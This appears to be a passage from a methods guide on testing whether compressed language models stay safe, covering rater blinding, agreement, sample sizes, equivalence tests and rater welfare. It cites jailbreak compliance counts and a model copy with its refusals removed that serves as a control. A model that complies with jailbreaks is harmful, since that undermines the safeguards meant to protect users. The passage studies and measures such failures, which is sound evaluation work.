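At least two people should label each reply independently, without seeing the other model version's reply to the same prompt. They should use separate labels for "unsafe", "over-refusing" and "incoherent" so that dangerous answers aren't confused with needless refusals or gibberish. Raters also need an "unsure" option. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, includes one and has raters judge harm within the legal and social context of the country concerned.

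Every reply should have its own random code. *Freely accessible large language models for parent education in pediatric immune thrombocytopenia* labelled its three chatbots A, B and C for all 40 questions. A rater who noticed that A wrote long answers could have recognised that chatbot every time.

Repetition, stray foreign characters or unfinished sentences can show raters which responses came from a compressed model, even when the models' names are hidden. *The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool*, a checklist for studies of medical chatbots, suggests testing for this by asking raters whether they could identify the source.

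Two medical studies checked whether raters could tell which system they were rating, with very different results. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* compared chatbots with and without access to clinical guidelines. The researchers removed revealing citations, but experts still correctly guessed which answers came from chatbots with access 98.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers therefore did not draw causal conclusions from the human ratings.

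In *Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns*, three orthodontists tried to identify which of three chatbots had written each answer. They were right 42%, 38% and 47% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and the researchers concluded that the blinding had worked. But each orthodontist saw only 30 answers in this check, so the standard error is about nine percentage points, and they may still have recognised some of the chatbots' styles.

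Raters should guess which version they rated after they finish labelling, and they should be able to answer "don't know", an option some clinical trials offer. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* (Petroff, Bacak and colleagues, 2024) describes considerable weaknesses in the two most common summary scores for such guesses. Teams should therefore publish the numbers of right, wrong and "don't know" answers for each version.

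Raters may identify the compressed model because its replies are worse, as when it writes gibberish, so a correct guess does not prove that a rater was biased. Asking raters to explain each guess helps show whether they recognized the model by its quality or its style. The team can also check whether the result holds for replies that raters could not identify, but this should not be the main result because it leaves out the most visibly damaged replies.

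Editing replies to hide their style can also remove evidence of whether they are safe. In *Validation of the safety, empathy and utility of a large language model*, researchers deleted up to three sentences from the beginning and end of each reply by Hazel, a chatbot for parents, because its sympathetic phrases were easy to recognise. This made some sense for comparing clinical usefulness, but in a safety test it could delete a refusal.

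### Are human ratings too noisy?

How well raters agree depends on what they are asked to judge. In the Hong Kong study, five clinicians rated the chatbots' usefulness on a five-point scale. Their intraclass correlation, the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers, was only 0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement. For safety, the clinicians discussed each answer and agreed on a label. An independent assessor who had not seen their decisions gave the same label to 248 of 250 answers (kappa 0.94).

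The contrast supports asking raters narrow questions with explicit rules. An and colleagues told raters to label an answer unsafe if, for example, it advised changing treatment without a doctor's approval. But the two figures are not directly comparable, because the usefulness ratings came from individuals and the safety labels from a group discussion. Most answers also had similar usefulness scores, which left little real variation for the raters to agree on. If 0.27 is the reliability of a single rater, averaging all five ratings would raise it to about 0.65, so using more raters would help.

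People may reward style over safety. *Almanac* (Zakka, Chaurasia and colleagues, 2023) compared ChatGPT with a medical system that looked up its answers in trusted sources. The medical system scored 18 points higher on factuality and resisted 95% of attempts to misdirect it, while ChatGPT resisted none. Physicians still preferred ChatGPT's answers 57% of the time. With one vote on each of the 130 questions, that preference would be only 1.6 standard errors above 50%, but it gives no sign that they favoured the safer system. Adding raters would not correct a shared taste for fluent answers. This is a good reason to ask raters whether a reply is unsafe instead of which reply is better.

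### How many prompts are enough?

When the original and compressed models answer the same prompts, only the prompts whose labels differ show which model is safer. McNemar's test gives the probability that chance alone would split those prompts between the two models at least as unevenly as observed. On Kaya's 400 held-out jailbreaks, the original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 54 prompts that the 4-bit version did not, and the reverse happened on 13. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven less than once in a million tries.

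At least six labels must change for the test to give a p-value below 0.05, even if every change is in the same direction. An and colleagues, for example, found that better instructions turned two unsafe chatbot answers into safe ones and made none worse, but the p-value was 0.50.

Finding no unsafe replies is also weaker evidence than it seems. With no unsafe replies to n prompts, the highest rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is

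1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a compressed model gives no unsafe replies to 150 test prompts, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of unsafe replies is about 2.0%. A service that receives 100,000 similar requests could then give up to about 2,000 unsafe replies. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 prompts, again with no unsafe replies.

Preference tests need large samples too. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 58% at the usual 5% significance level, a team needs

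((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.58 × 0.42)) / 0.08)² ≈ 304

comparisons, not counting ties. With 150, the number that Marchisio and colleagues used for each language and set of prompts, the chance is only about 50%.

When samples are small, finding "no significant difference" is also weak evidence of safety. Singh analysed 1,707 published comparisons between compressed models and their baselines. In 71% of them, the difference in accuracy was not significant, but the data could not rule out a gap of two points or more.

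An equivalence test addresses this problem. Before running it, the team chooses a margin m, the largest difference it would accept. The compressed model passes if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −m and +m. If the true difference is zero and a share d of the labels change in either direction, an 80% chance of passing requires about

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × d / m²

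prompts. Singh's published formula has 0.84 in place of 1.28, which gives a 60% chance of passing, not the stated 80%, because the interval has to stay within the margin at both ends. These are the approximate numbers with 1.28:

| Share of labels that change | Margin of 5 points | Margin of 3 points | Margin of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 170 | 480 | 1,070 |
| 10% | 340 | 950 | 2,140 |
| 18% | 620 | 1,710 | 3,850 |

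In Kaya's test with supplied openings, 4-bit quantization changed about 18% of the labels for two of the models. If a team only needs to rule out an increase in unsafe replies, 0.84 is the right value and the required sample sizes fall by about 28%. They rise if the true difference is not zero.

The margin should depend on the baseline. A margin of five percentage points might be tolerable for a model that already complies with 40% of jailbreaks, but it would let another model's unsafe rate rise from 1% to 6%. Teams should also fix the margin before seeing the results. Singh examined 16 published equivalence claims and found none with a margin stated in advance.

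Testing many groups of prompts raises the chance of a false alarm. If a team runs 15 independent tests at the 5% level, one for each of three kinds of prompt in five languages, the chance of at least one false alarm is 54%. The team should choose its main tests beforehand and correct the others for multiple comparisons.

### A worked case

Kaplan's September 2026 study combined several of these precautions, although it measured answer quality, not safety. Each altered version of Qwen2.5-7B answered every prompt once. Its score on each prompt was the language-model judge's rating of its reply, on the seven-point scale, minus the average rating of the original's two replies. For example, if the original's replies got 6 and 7 and the 4-bit version's reply got 6, the score was −0.5.

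The second reply from the original model makes the comparison more reliable. With only one, an unusually bad reply would make every altered version look better on that prompt. The correlation between the versions' scores on the same prompt was 0.49 in a pilot with one original reply per prompt, and fell to 0.12 with two.

One of Kaplan's two kinds of control was speculative decoding with strict checking, which in theory gives exactly the same probabilities as the original model. Any difference in quality would therefore point to a fault in the experiment, and Kaplan found two this way during development. In the final test the control scored +0.05, consistent with zero. When Kaplan repeated the study with Llama-3.1-8B, the control scored −0.14, with a confidence interval just below zero, and Kaplan could not fully explain why.

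The other control used versions already known to be worse. Two versions that skipped layers had lost 0.59 and 1.05 points in earlier tests. This time they lost 1.07 and 1.67, so the method detected both losses and ranked them correctly, although both were larger than predicted.

The 4-bit version passed the equivalence test at the 0.3-point margin Kaplan set in advance, with an average score of +0.01 and a 95% interval from −0.10 to +0.12. But the 40 Chinese prompts are too few to support Kaplan's claim of equivalence in Chinese. Their average was −0.16, and the published figures imply a 90% interval reaching about −0.38, beyond the 0.3-point margin. Compression to 3 bits lowered the score by 0.7 points for Qwen and 1.8 for Llama, so a result for one model does not carry over to another.

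To adapt this design to safety, a team could use the prompts from step 2 and replace the ratings with safety labels. The version known to be worse could be a copy with its refusals removed, like the one that Kharinaev and colleagues used. If the test does not flag that copy, a good result for the compressed model is only weak evidence that compression preserved its safety.

A safety test would also need more human checking, since Kaplan reviewed only 32 of the judge's ratings by hand. The judge's inconsistency accounted for 8% of the variance in Qwen's scores, so Kaplan recommends adding prompts before looking for a better judge. More prompts reduce the effect of random errors, but if a judge consistently misses one kind of harmful reply, they make the wrong result look more certain without correcting it.

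### The cost to the team and the raters

Labelling replies one at a time may be much cheaper than comparing pairs. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues estimated that comparing four models would cost €169 with individual ratings and €3,673 with pairwise choices. They based the estimates on only five participants per method, and their pairwise participants compared all 28 pairs of eight texts. Comparing two models would need fewer pairs, so the saving would probably be smaller. GPT-4 came first with every method, but the order of the other models changed.

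A small human check is practical. If two people each label 200 replies from the baseline and 200 from the compressed model, at one minute per reply, the work takes about 13 hours in total. By contrast, the five linguists in the study by Kharinaev and colleagues produced more than 21,000 labels. Expert raters and more languages would raise the cost.

Reading harmful replies can also hurt the people who label them. *Locating Risk* (2025) lists secondary trauma, burnout and post-traumatic stress disorder among the documented effects of work with disturbing content. *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026) recommends limiting daily exposure, letting raters opt out, offering mental health support and sharing difficult material among more people. The companies that supplied raters for *Pluralis v0.1* also used scheduled breaks and rotated tasks.

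These protections affect how the team should assign replies to raters. If one rater labels mostly baseline replies and another mostly compressed ones, differences in their strictness or fatigue could look like a safety loss. Each session should therefore contain a random mix of replies from both versions, including harmless ones. If a rater stops early, one replacement should label all the remaining replies from both versions.
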